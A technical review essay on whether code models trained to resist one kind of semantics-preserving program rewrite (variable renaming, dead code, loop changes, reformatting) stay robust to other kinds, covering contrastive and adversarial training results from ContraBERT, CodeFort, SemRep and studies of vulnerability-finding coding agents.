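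Suppose *t* is 0.1, and *q* has a similarity of 0.9 with its partner and 0.5 and 0.1 with two unrelated programs. The loss is then about 0.02. If renaming the variables lowers the first similarity to 0.4, the loss rises to 1.33, and training adjusts the weights to make the two versions more similar again.

Contrastive learning can use far more code than adversarial training because it doesn't need a correct label for every program. Of the 1.8 million functions that Jain and colleagues used, only 81,487 had both a name and documentation. Adversarial training also only requires the model to predict the correct label under attack, whereas an encoder trained with contrastive learning can be fine-tuned for several tasks.

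The contrastive loss only trains the model to ignore what the training rewrites change. The review *Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) describes the same effect on images, where the model becomes invariant to the particular changes that the designer applied. Training may even make the model more sensitive to other rewrites. If no training rewrite changes a loop, both versions of a program have the same kind of loop, while many other programs have a different one. Encoding the kind of loop then helps the model match the two versions, which lowers the loss.

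### Three kinds of unseen rewrite

A rewrite can be new to a model in three ways:

- **A new combination.** The model trains on renamed variables and on exchanged loops separately, and the test applies both to one program.
- **A new programming language.** The model trains on rewritten Java, and the test uses the same rewrites in C++.
- **A new transformation type.** The model trains on renamed variables, and the test inserts dead code.

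Ramakrishnan and colleagues' five-step sequences were new combinations of rewrites, whereas a language model designed twenty new types of rewrite for *Auto-SPT*. Only tests on new types can show whether robustness extends beyond the rewrites that the designer thought of.

The robustness test in Jain and colleagues covers none of the three. A model decides whether two JavaScript programs solve the same problem. An attacker rewrites one of the programs in several ways, using the transformations from training, and keeps the version that most harms the model's prediction. The score is the probability, in percent, that the model rates a random pair of solutions to the same problem as more similar than a random pair of solutions to different problems, so guessing gives 50.

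| Pretraining | Original programs | Worst of 4 rewrites | Worst of 16 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked tokens | 74.04 | 25.83 | 4.51 |
| Contrastive | 75.73 | 64.97 | 58.32 |
| Both | 79.39 | 37.81 | 10.09 |

Masked-token training, the usual way to pretrain an encoder, hides some tokens and trains the model to fill them in. Combining it with contrastive learning gave the best score on original programs but lost most of the robustness. This may be because training a model to fill in hidden variable names rewards keeping track of names. Later methods for code still often combine the two losses.

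### New combinations and new languages

*Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* tests models on new combinations of rewrites and on new languages. It continues the pretraining of CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and two ContraBERT models that already had some contrastive training. Each of these four encoders has about 125 million parameters. The training data are Java and Python functions, each rewritten with one of six operators. The operators are variable renaming, two loop conversions, two increment rewrites (`x++` to `x += 1`, and `x += 1` to `x = x + 1`) and branch reversal. Only renaming, the second increment rewrite and branch reversal apply to Python.

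Because each function has several rewritten versions, two of them can land in the same training batch. InfoNCE would treat the extra version as a different program and push it away. The paper therefore uses a loss that allows several partners:

```
loss = −(1/|A|) Σ_(i in A) (1/|P(i)|) Σ_(p in P(i)) log [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_(j ≠ i) exp(z_i · z_j / τ) ]
```

Here *z_i* is the vector of program *i*, scaled to length 1, and *P(i)* contains all other versions of the same function in the batch. *A* is the set of programs with at least one such version, and *τ* is the temperature. If a function enters the batch twice, each time with a rewritten version, it has four vectors, each with three partners. InfoNCE would count only one of the three as a match.

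Some training pairs contain the same code twice with different tokens hidden, which gives the model easier examples. The full objective also includes the masked-token loss on original and rewritten code.

After this training, the models are fine-tuned on ordinary programs for two tasks. In clone detection, they take a program and search a collection for other solutions to the same problem. Mean average precision measures how high those solutions rank. In classification, they predict which problem a program solves. Programs in the transformed test sets have gone through all six operators in turn, where the language allows. The table shows GraphCodeBERT's scores before and after the extra pretraining.

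| Dataset | Clone detection, original | Clone detection, transformed | Classification, original | Classification, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java250 | 82.15 → 84.41 | 53.52 → 62.30 | 97.97 → 98.08 | 67.51 → 71.30 |
| Python800 | 86.06 → 86.73 | 65.89 → 73.91 | 99.06 → 99.09 | 78.52 → 84.60 |
| C++1400 | 58.76 → 59.23 | 30.26 → 33.68 | 89.70 → 90.00 | 41.52 → 44.23 |
| POJ104 (C/C++) | 84.09 → 90.66 | 58.63 → 67.32 | 98.68 → 98.54 | 52.03 → 52.66 |

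Every model improved on every transformed test set, by a median of 8.1 points on clone detection and 3.6 on classification. But the training restored only a median of 29.6% of the performance originally lost to the transformations on clone detection, and 8.7% on classification.

Some of the gain is a general improvement that also appears on the original programs. On POJ104, for instance, GraphCodeBERT gained 8.7 points on transformed programs and 6.6 on the originals. Subtracting each model's gain on original programs leaves a median gain of 4.4 points on clone detection.

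The contrastive loss accounts for only part of the benefit. CodeBERT trained on original and rewritten code with the masked-token loss alone gained an average of 3.9 points on the four transformed clone detection sets, compared with 7.1 points for the full method. Slightly more than half of the gain therefore came without the contrastive loss, although the paper calls that loss the main source of the improvement. This part of the gain could come from seeing rewritten code or from longer pretraining, since the paper doesn't include a model that continued training on original code only.

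The gains in C and C++ show that robustness can carry over to another language. Averaged over the four encoders, clone detection on transformed programs improved by 4.8 points on the two C/C++ datasets and by 9.0 on the Java and Python ones. Fine-tuning includes ordinary C and C++ programs, so only the rewritten ones are new to the models. Loops and conditions are also written in nearly the same way in Java and C++. Transfer to a language with a very different syntax would be a harder test.

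The paper rightly claims invariance only to its own family of operators. The models trained on every edit in the test, so they could do well by learning six separate rules. The test never inserts dead code, reorders statements or changes comments. The combined edits may also be simpler than they sound. If the test turns `while` loops into `for` loops before doing the reverse, the second conversion undoes the first, and nearly every loop ends up as a `while` loop. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or less mean little.

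### Adversarial pairs

The rewrites in these experiments are random or fixed. Jia, Srikant and colleagues (2022), in *CLAWSAT*, add adversarial ones, which an attack chooses to move a program's vector as far as possible from the original:

```
min_w  E_x [ ℓ(w, x, r(x)) + ℓ(w, r(x), a(x)) ],   where a(x) = argmax_(x') ℓ(w, x, x')
```

Here *ℓ* is a contrastive loss similar to InfoNCE, *r(x)* is a random rewrite of program *x*, and *a(x)* is the rewrite with the highest loss. This resembles the min-max objective of adversarial training, except that the attacker tries to separate two vectors rather than cause a wrong label.

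ClawSAT then fine-tunes the model on labelled programs with a lighter form of adversarial training, which generates attacks in a separate pass once per epoch. The table gives F1 for Python code summarization with an LSTM.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Original programs | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ordinary | 33.33 | 26.16 |
| None | adversarial, every batch | 33.03 | 32.20 |
| Random rewrites | ordinary | 36.28 | 28.97 |
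| Random and adversarial rewrites | ordinary | 36.57 | 29.97 |
| Random rewrites | adversarial, once per epoch | 41.01 | 39.80 |
| Random and adversarial rewrites | adversarial, once per epoch | 42.12 | 40.70 |

The adversarial pairs add about one point under attack, while the fine-tuning method adds about eleven. Jia and colleagues did not test the once-per-epoch method without contrastive pretraining, so it is unclear how much the pretraining contributes to the final score. They found that heavy fine-tuning can override what a model learned in pretraining. With adversarial training in every batch, models with the two kinds of pretraining ended up almost equally robust.

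ClawSAT tests new combinations in a limited way. Training attacks edit one place in each program, and the test edits up to five. With five edits, ClawSAT's F1 falls from 40.70 to 38.10, while the F1 of the model with random pairs and ordinary fine-tuning falls from 28.97 to 25.14.

The study does not clearly test unseen types of rewrite. Its attacks either replace something (a variable, parameter or field name, or a true/false value) or insert a print statement or dead code, and the main experiment trains and tests on both groups. Jia and colleagues also fine-tuned on each group alone. F1 under attack was about 40 with replacements alone, about 35 with insertions alone, and between 40 and 41 with both. If all these scores come from the full attack, training on replacements also covers insertions, but training on insertions does not cover replacements. This would fit the code2vec results,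 where training against renaming protected against an inserted variable. But the paper does not specify which attack produced each score, and an attack that mostly uses replacements would give the same pattern.

### Leaving out a transformation type

*ContraBERT* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest test on a new type of rewrite. It continued the pretraining of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT with a contrastive loss and a masked-token loss, using nine kinds of edit. Four change a function's comment, for example by translating it into German and back. The other five change the code by renaming the function, renaming variables, inserting dead code, reordering independent statements, or deleting a random line. Deleting a line can change the program's behaviour.

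They then removed one edit at a time, repeated the pretraining, and tested clone detection without fine-tuning. The test randomly renames up to eight variables in programs the model had handled correctly. The table shows the percentage it still handled correctly.

| Edit left out of training | ContraBERT from CodeBERT | ContraBERT from GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 65.4% |
| Function renaming | 63.4% | 63.4% |
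| Statement reordering | 61.9% | 61.7% |
| Dead-code insertion | 61.8% | 61.2% |
| Variable renaming | 29.1% | 30.9% |

The original CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT scored around 40%. Training on the eight other edits therefore did not visibly protect against variable renaming, even though two of those edits are closely related to it. One renames functions, and the other inserts a copy of an assignment with new variable names.

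The models trained without variable renaming score even lower than the original models. This would be expected if contrastive learning trains a model to rely on whatever the rewrites leave unchanged, since variable names make it easy to recognise two versions of the same program. The comparison is good evidence against transfer, but only weak evidence that the training did harm, because each model was tested on a different set of programs, limited to those it first got right. The CodeBERT version trained without variable renaming got 8,665 of 12,000 right, and the full version got 10,463.

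Other families of rewrites helped a little when training also included variable renaming. Leaving out dead-code insertion lowered performance by 3 to 4 points, and leaving out reordering lowered it by about as much. Some of these differences may be noise between training runs.

The results in *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* provide another test of ContraBERT, although the paper does not present them as one. ContraBERT's training included variable renaming, but no loop conversions, branch swaps or increment rewrites. On the transformed clone detection sets for Java, Python and C++1400, the two ContraBERT models scored within 1.5 points of the encoders they started from, with some scores higher and some lower. On the transformed POJ104 set, they scored 6.8 and 5.6 points higher than those encoders, but they also scored 4.1 and 6.7 points higher on the original programs.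 The classification results were more mixed, with one gain of 9.4 points on Python.

Surprisingly, ContraBERT did not do better here, even though every transformed program included renaming. The five unfamiliar rewrites may have lowered its performance enough to hide the benefit, or fine-tuning may have removed some of its robustness, as in the experiments of Jia and colleagues.

*Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) tested the same models on a wider range of rewrites. GPT-4 rewrote programs according to 28 instructions, including loop exchanges, new function parameters and added print statements. The study kept only rewrites that passed the tests on the programming site LeetCode and made the requested change and no others. On rewrites of programs that all the compared models had attributed correctly, CodeBERT named the wrong author in 13.40% of cases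 and its ContraBERT version in 10.96%. The rates were 11.77% for GraphCodeBERT and 11.22% for its ContraBERT version.

The ContraBERT models did much better on variable renaming, function renaming and statement reordering, all of which were in their training. These three are among the 28 instructions, so they may account for part of the small average gain. Authorship is also an awkward task for this test, because contrastive training teaches the model to ignore style.

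Contrastive training gave only limited protection, even against renaming. The study also ran ALERT, which searches for names that make a model fail, against five models, including both ContraBERT versions. ALERT succeeded in at least 67% of cases against each model. Contrastive training on random names evidently leaves many harmful names that a search can still find.

### Guaranteed equivalence

A model can also be built so that certain rewrites cannot affect it. *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this for reorderings of independent statements. Its model, SymC, replaces the token positions that a Transformer normally receives with distances in a graph that shows which statements depend on which others. Swapping two independent statements leaves these distances unchanged, so the prediction stays the same. In the paper's test, such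 reorderings changed 18% of the function names predicted by Code Llama, an open model from Meta, and none of SymC's.

Pei and colleagues also tested SymC on new types of rewrite, including variable renaming, loop exchange and unused statements. Its F1 was 16.1% higher than GPT-4's, but Code Llama's was 10% higher than SymC's. These comparisons don't show whether invariance to reordering helps with other rewrites, because the models are very different and the scores measure overall performance, not how much a rewrite lowers it. Pei and colleagues also built versions of SymC without guaranteed invariance, but compared them on another task. Running those versions on the new types of rewrite would be a direct test.

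The method would also be hard to extend to every family of rewrites because it relies on group theory, in which every transformation must have an inverse. Renaming meets this requirement, but Pei and colleagues note that inserting and deleting code do not.

### Training a model to write equivalent programs

*SEMREP* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write equivalent programs itself. It starts from the open model QwQ-32B and uses reinforcement learning in two stages of equal length. In the first, the model earns a reward for writing a version of a program that isn't an exact copy, compiles, and gives the same outputs on a set of tests. In the second, it earns a reward for following an editing instruction without breaking the rest of the program.

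Given an editing task, SemRep first writes an equivalent version of the program and then edits that version. In one example, it was told to run a series of language model calls in parallel. It first moved the code for a single call into a helper function, which didn't change the result, and then ran the helper for all the models at once. A comparison model that attempted the edit in one step wrote code that returned the answers in the wrong order.

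The researchers tested robustness by changing the documentation, syntax and formatting of programs in EditBench, a benchmark of realistic editing tasks. The fine-tuned QwQ-32B in the table was trained for as many steps as SemRep, but only on editing.

| Model | Tasks solved after rewriting | Tasks with the same outcome as before |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 47.22% | 76.85% |
| QwQ-32B, fine-tuned on editing | 50.93% | 75.00% |
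| OpenAI's o4-mini | 53.70% | 83.33% |
| SemRep | 53.70% | 88.89% |

Rewriting changed SemRep's outcome on 11% of the tasks, compared with 25% for the fine-tuned model, but their success rates fell by similar amounts. In the main experiment, SemRep solved 57.41% of the original tasks and the fine-tuned model solved 53.70%. Relative to those figures, the drops were 3.7 and 2.8 percentage points, respectively. The fine-tuned model's changes from failure to success mostly offset its changes from success to failure.

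Some of those changes may be due to chance rather than rewriting. The models' output is partly random, so a model could solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Running each model twice on the original tasks would show how often this happens.

It is also unclear whether any of the test's rewrites were new to SemRep. Its training prompt suggests restructuring the code, renaming variables and using equivalent operations, which overlap with the syntax changes in the test. The model otherwise chose its own rewrites, so there is no fixed list of training transformations to compare with the test. A record of the programs it wrote during training would make that comparison possible.

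## Do the findings hold for large generative models and coding agents?

Large generative models and coding agents still fail when someone rewrites a program without changing its behaviour. In tests from October 2026, common refactorings lowered the average success rate of vulnerability-finding agents from 32.8% to 19.1%. Hardly any evidence exists on whether training these models on one kind of rewrite protects them against another. The most extensive training experiment used the same transformations in training and testing, and by far its largest gain was on programs with dead code inserted.

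### What changes when a model writes code

Most of the models discussed so far learned one task from labelled programs. A generative model first learns to predict the next token in a large amount of public code, which contains many ways of writing the same loop. Further training on ordinary code can also make it more robust, so it is especially important to include a comparison model trained for just as long on unmodified programs.

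Researchers also score these models differently, by running the generated code against tests and usually reporting pass@1, the share of problems the model solves at the first attempt. The input often includes an English description, so an attack can change its wording as well as the code.

The correct output may also change with the rewrite. Suppose a model has to complete `countPositive`, and an attacker has renamed `total` to `var1` in the first half. The model must now write `return var1;`, because `return total;` would not compile. If the attacker has inserted dead code instead, `return total;` is still correct. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CodeFort*, call the renaming context-sensitive and the dead code context-free. For a rewrite *T*, the definitions are

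```
context-free       correct( T(prompt) + completion )
context-sensitive  correct( T(prompt) + T(completion) )  and not  correct( T(prompt) + completion )
```

where *completion* is the original ending of the program and "correct" means that the whole program passes its tests.

### Training on ReCode's transformations

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen, an open family of code generators, at 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They rewrote a quarter of the training programs with up to two transformations from ReCode, the benchmark that also supplied the weaker implementations in *Auto-SPT*. ReCode groups its transformations by whether they change docstrings (the English descriptions inside functions), function names, syntax or format.

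Plain data augmentation has a drawback for generative models. They learn to produce every token of their training text, so training on programs with dead code also teaches them to write dead code. CodeFort therefore leaves out of the loss any unnatural token that a context-free rewrite added:

```
masked loss = − Σ_(i not added by a context-free rewrite)  log p(x_i | x_1 … x_(i−1))
```

It also keeps the original of each rewritten program in the same batch and penalises differences between the model's predictions for the two versions, at the tokens they share:

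```
pairing loss = Σ_(i in shared tokens)  KL( p(· | rewritten code before i) ‖ p(· | original code before i) )
```

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A third loss penalises any change in the predictions when a tenth of the variable and function names are hidden, so that the model depends less on particular names.

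The test uses ten random versions of each problem for each transformation. The table shows the percentage of problems that the 6-billion-parameter model solved in the worst case for each category. All four categories were also in the training data.

| Category | Original model | Fine-tuned on ordinary code | Data augmentation | CodeFort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstrings | 12.83 | 20.21 | 20.51 | 23.13 |
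| Function names | 14.36 | 22.18 | 21.88 | 22.53 |
| Syntax | 2.20 | 2.58 | 27.66 | 27.70 |
| Format | 25.47 | 35.80 | 42.18 | 44.87 |

Fine-tuning on ordinary code produces nearly all of the gain on function names and more than half of the gain on docstrings and format. Only the syntax gain comes almost entirely from training on rewritten programs, and plain augmentation produces as large a syntax gain as the full method.

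ReCode's syntax category combines inserted code, renaming and structural rewrites. In these tests, the model receives the description and the first half of the solution. Results improved by very different amounts across the individual transformations.

| Transformation | Family | Fine-tuned on ordinary code | CodeFort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.46 | 53.16 |
| Dead-code insertion | insertion | 3.32 | 41.16 |
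| Variable renaming, most harmful of three versions | names | 37.07 | 36.03 |
| Loop exchange | structure | 50.35 | 50.81 |
| Swapped operands | structure | 51.53 | 51.60 |
| Added blank lines | formatting | 39.74 | 48.58 |

Dead code alone had kept the syntax score near zero, because a category's worst-case score cannot exceed the score for its most harmful transformation. CodeFort restored 74% of the performance lost to dead code and 60% of that lost to blank lines. It restored none of the 17 points lost to variable renaming, although the training data also included renaming. One possible reason is that the training set contained too few renamings, which Zhang and colleagues suggest as an explanation for the weak results on function names.

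In one example, a function checks whether all numbers in a list are different. After the line that tests for this, ReCode inserts `if False:` and `return True`. The ordinary model then writes `return False`, as if the dead code had already handled the true case, while the CodeFort model writes both returns correctly. But ReCode generated the dead code for both training and testing, so the CodeFort model may have learned only ReCode's templates.

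The experiment doesn't measure transfer between families of rewrites, because the training data includes every family. The ablations don't measure it either, since they change the loss for context-free or context-sensitive rewrites but still train on both. Leaving dead code out of the training set would be informative, because it is the transformation with the most lost performance to recover.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a contrastive loss on whole programs, similar to the one in ContraBERT. This loss raised the smallest model's average robust score only from 7.52 to 7.79. They suggest that one vector per program is too coarse for a model that predicts each token. The benefits of contrastive training for encoders may therefore not extend to generative models.

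They did not try adversarial training because of the computation it requires. An attack that tests replacements for every token would need at least 4,096 runs of the model for a single 4,096-token input.

### Transfer between changes to the prompt

For generative models, the closest thing to a train-by-test table concerns the wording of requests. Liu and colleagues trained 198 fine-tuned models on ordinary or altered task descriptions. They measured robustness by relative degradation, which is the drop in pass@1 on altered descriptions divided by pass@1 on the original ones.

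Relative degradation across six base models averaged 78.2% before fine-tuning, 12.8% after fine-tuning on ordinary descriptions and 8.2% after fine-tuning on altered ones. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself, as it did for three of the four categories in CodeFort. Pass@1 on altered descriptions rose from 6.2% to 26.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 26.8% with fine-tuning on altered ones. However, training on altered descriptions usually lowered pass@1 on unaltered ones by about 1 to 3 points.

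For the smallest model, StarCoderBase-1B, Liu and colleagues report results for every combination of training and test level. Character-level changes are typos and case changes, word-level changes include replacing words with synonyms, and sentence-level changes alter the tense or translate the text into another language and back. The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems.

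| Test descriptions | Ordinary fine-tuning | Trained on characters | Trained on words | Trained on sentences | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 21.3 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 20.7 | 20.2 |
| Characters | 14.3 | 15.6 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Words | 18.4 | 15.2 | 16.5 | 17.6 | 18.5 |
| Sentences | 18.9 | 16.6 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 |

Six of the results come from training a model on one level of change and testing it on another. On average, pass@1 was 1.2 points lower in these tests than after ordinary fine-tuning, and only the two tests on character-level changes showed a gain. Training on all three levels did at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning on every altered test set, but the model had already seen those kinds of change in training.

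After training on word changes, the model solves 16.8% of the problems with sentence-level changes, compared with 18.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its relative degradation gives a more favourable impression, at 1.75% compared with 11.27%, because the model had already become worse on the unaltered problems. The same kind of loss on unaltered inputs complicates the results of Risse and Böhme.

Robustness carries over somewhat between character-level changes. Changes of case lowered pass@1 to 14.8% for the model with ordinary fine-tuning. Training on swapped characters raised this to 16.3%, the same as training on changes of case. These differences are small, since one percentage point is fewer than two of the 161 problems. Liu and colleagues note that they did not study the effect of changing function and variable names.

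### Robustness without training on rewritten programs

Two studies from early 2026 made models more robust without training them on rewritten programs. In that sense, every family of rewrites in their tests was new to the models, but the gains varied across families.

Rahman, Tong and Le (2026), in *ConceptCoder*, trained vulnerability detectors to recognise what each statement does before judging the whole function. They defined seven concepts, including memory allocation, memory release, null check and bounds check, and used static analysis to label each statement. A call to `free(p)`, for example, is a memory release whatever the variable is called. The model learns to predict these labels and bases its final decision on them.

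They fine-tuned nine open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, with and without the concepts. They then tested them on code containing variable names and dead library calls taken from the opposite class, as in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*. Average F1 under this attack was 18.3 with ordinary fine-tuning and 26.3 with the concepts.

This is an improvement, but both scores are very low. On the original programs for the four vulnerability types behind the concepts, the averages were 66.3 and 72.2. If the attack used the same test set, about six of the eight points gained reflect a general improvement, and only two come from a smaller drop under attack. Rahman and colleagues give one score for names and dead code together, so the result doesn't show whether the concepts helped against both. Testing each separately would be easy and would show whether learning what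 statements do protects models across families of rewrites.

The second approach changes the model's input format to avoid the sensitivity to spacing that subword tokens cause. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models mostly on compressed code, with about a tenth of the samples as raw bytes, and used only raw bytes at inference. The compressed form was either ordinary tokens or the output of a small neural compressor.

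They tested models with 7 billion parameters on ReCode and counted a problem as solved only if the model solved all five versions of it. The last column averages the four categories.

| Model | Pass@1, original prompts | Robust pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 32.9 | 14.9 |
| Bytes only | 26.2 | 18.7 |
| Trained mainly on tokens, run on bytes | 32.9 | 19.1 |
| Trained mainly on neural compression, run on bytes | 30.5 | 19.8 |

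The models differed most on formatting changes, which sharply reduced the token model's performance but left the byte models' performance close to normal. Syntax rewrites still severely reduced the performance of all four models. Robustness to formatting therefore did not bring comparable robustness to inserted code or renaming.

A simpler test shows that the gain depends directly on the input. Zheng and colleagues added white space to the end of HumanEval prompts. One newline lowered the token model's pass@1 from 34.15% to 3.05%, and two lowered it to 0%. The model trained mainly on tokens but run on bytes stayed between 31.10% and 34.15% for all the endings they tried.

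The neural compressor may also act as a kind of formatting augmentation, because it often gives the same code to pieces of text that differ only in a few final characters, such as spaces and line breaks. However, the model trained only on bytes was also robust to formatting, so this effect is at most a small part of the explanation.

### Program repair and differences within a family

Several recent studies measure which rewrites harm a model but don't train against them. They therefore can't demonstrate transfer, but they show where training might restore lost performance. *HEJ-Robust* (Rabbi and Yang, 2026) applied eight transformations to 164 short Java programs with known bugs, producing 1,450 test cases. It tested five models on repairing them, with ten attempts per bug. The models are versions of PLBART and CodeT5 already fine-tuned for repair, so they are small and old compared with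 current coding agents.

The table averages the success rates of the five models. It omits one transformation that applied to only seven programs.

| Transformation | Family | Original programs | Rewritten programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local variable renaming | names | 20.8% | 9.7% |
| Method renaming | names | 23.0% | 21.7% |
| Parameter renaming | names | 22.0% | 21.8% |
| Log statement | insertion | 21.6% | 20.8% |
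| Try/catch block | insertion | 21.8% | 16.1% |
| Loop exchange | structure | 24.1% | 22.1% |
| Swapped sides of a comparison | structure | 20.9% | 18.9% |

Renaming a local variable more than halved the success rate, while renaming a parameter had almost no effect, even though both used the same method to choose a natural-looking name. Rabbi and Yang suggest that the models rely heavily on familiar names, which would explain the loss for local variables but would also predict a similar loss for parameters. The losses vary more among the three kinds of renaming than the average losses vary among the three families. Parameter renaming alone would therefore be a poor test of transfer for these models.

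The result for try/catch blocks may include faulty rewrites. In the paper's example, the declaration `int r = f(s);` moves inside a `try` block. Java code after the block can no longer use `r`, so a program that needs it there would fail to compile.

### Agents and natural refactorings

Agents can search a project and follow a function across files, which gives them more ways to cope with an unfamiliar program. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* tests whether this makes them robust. It covers nine combinations of a model, such as GPT-6 Sol or Claude Mythos 5.2, and a harness, the software that lets the model use tools.

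The tasks come from CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities in open-source projects. An agent has to produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a project but not the repaired one. In this experiment, the agent could read the source but not build or run the project. A real attacker could test an input and revise it, so the measured losses may be larger than in practice.

The researchers compared two sets of transformations. The synthetic set has six familiar rewrites: removing comments, reformatting, renaming identifiers, turning `if` into `switch`, inserting dead code and replacing loops with recursion. For the natural set, a language model extracted recurring changes from 2,047 C and C++ commits (recorded changes to a project). The researchers kept the 21 most frequent, such as moving repeated statements into a shared function, replacing nested branches with early exits,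 and checking return values. In a separate run, the language model applied each change to a whole project. They then rebuilt the project, ran its tests and confirmed that the known input still caused the crash.

Natural transformations lowered the success rate by an average of 12.3 to 14.1 percentage points, depending on whether they were aimed at performance, robustness or structure. Synthetic transformations lowered it by 5.9 points. The natural ones lowered it more in all nine combinations, by an average of 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 10.4). The sample is small, with at most 18 projects per transformation, but eight randomly chosen extra tasks gave similar or larger relative losses.

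Within the synthetic set, the effects differed widely between families of transformations. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, found 63.3% of the vulnerabilities in the original projects. Its success rate fell to 53.3% when comments were removed, 46.7% when dead code was added and 30.0% when identifiers were renamed. Renaming lowered the rate more than the average natural transformation, which left it at 36.8%. This is partly because a language model chose the new names and could make them misleading in context, whereas names from fixed rules did less harm.

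Natural and synthetic transformations differ more in how well an agent can undo them. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol extra money to spend on rewriting each project before analysing it, and told it which transformation they had used. This recovered 25.9 points on the synthetic transformations but only 3.5 on the natural ones. SemRep also rewrites a program before working on it, but it was trained to do so. The agent needed no new training, but rewriting worked well only for changes that the agent could recognise and reverse.

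Quadrupling the agent's usual budget did not close the gap either, as its success rate on six of the most harmful natural transformations levelled off at about 42%. In 80% of the failures on natural transformations that the researchers examined, the agent had stopped with an input that did not trigger the bug, so it had usually not run out of money.

The agents' sensitivity to ordinary commits does not justify the paper's conclusion that pretraining with data augmentation is an ineffective defence. Pretraining on many commits exposes a model to different ways of writing code, but it doesn't teach the model that two versions of a project contain the same vulnerability. Training on rewritten programs that keep their original labels does teach this.

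None of the studies in this section trains a model from 2025 or 2026 on one family of program rewrites and tests it on another. The agent study already has most of the material for such an experiment. Each of its transformed projects has a known crashing input, which could be used to compute the reward for training one agent on renamed projects and another on restructured ones.
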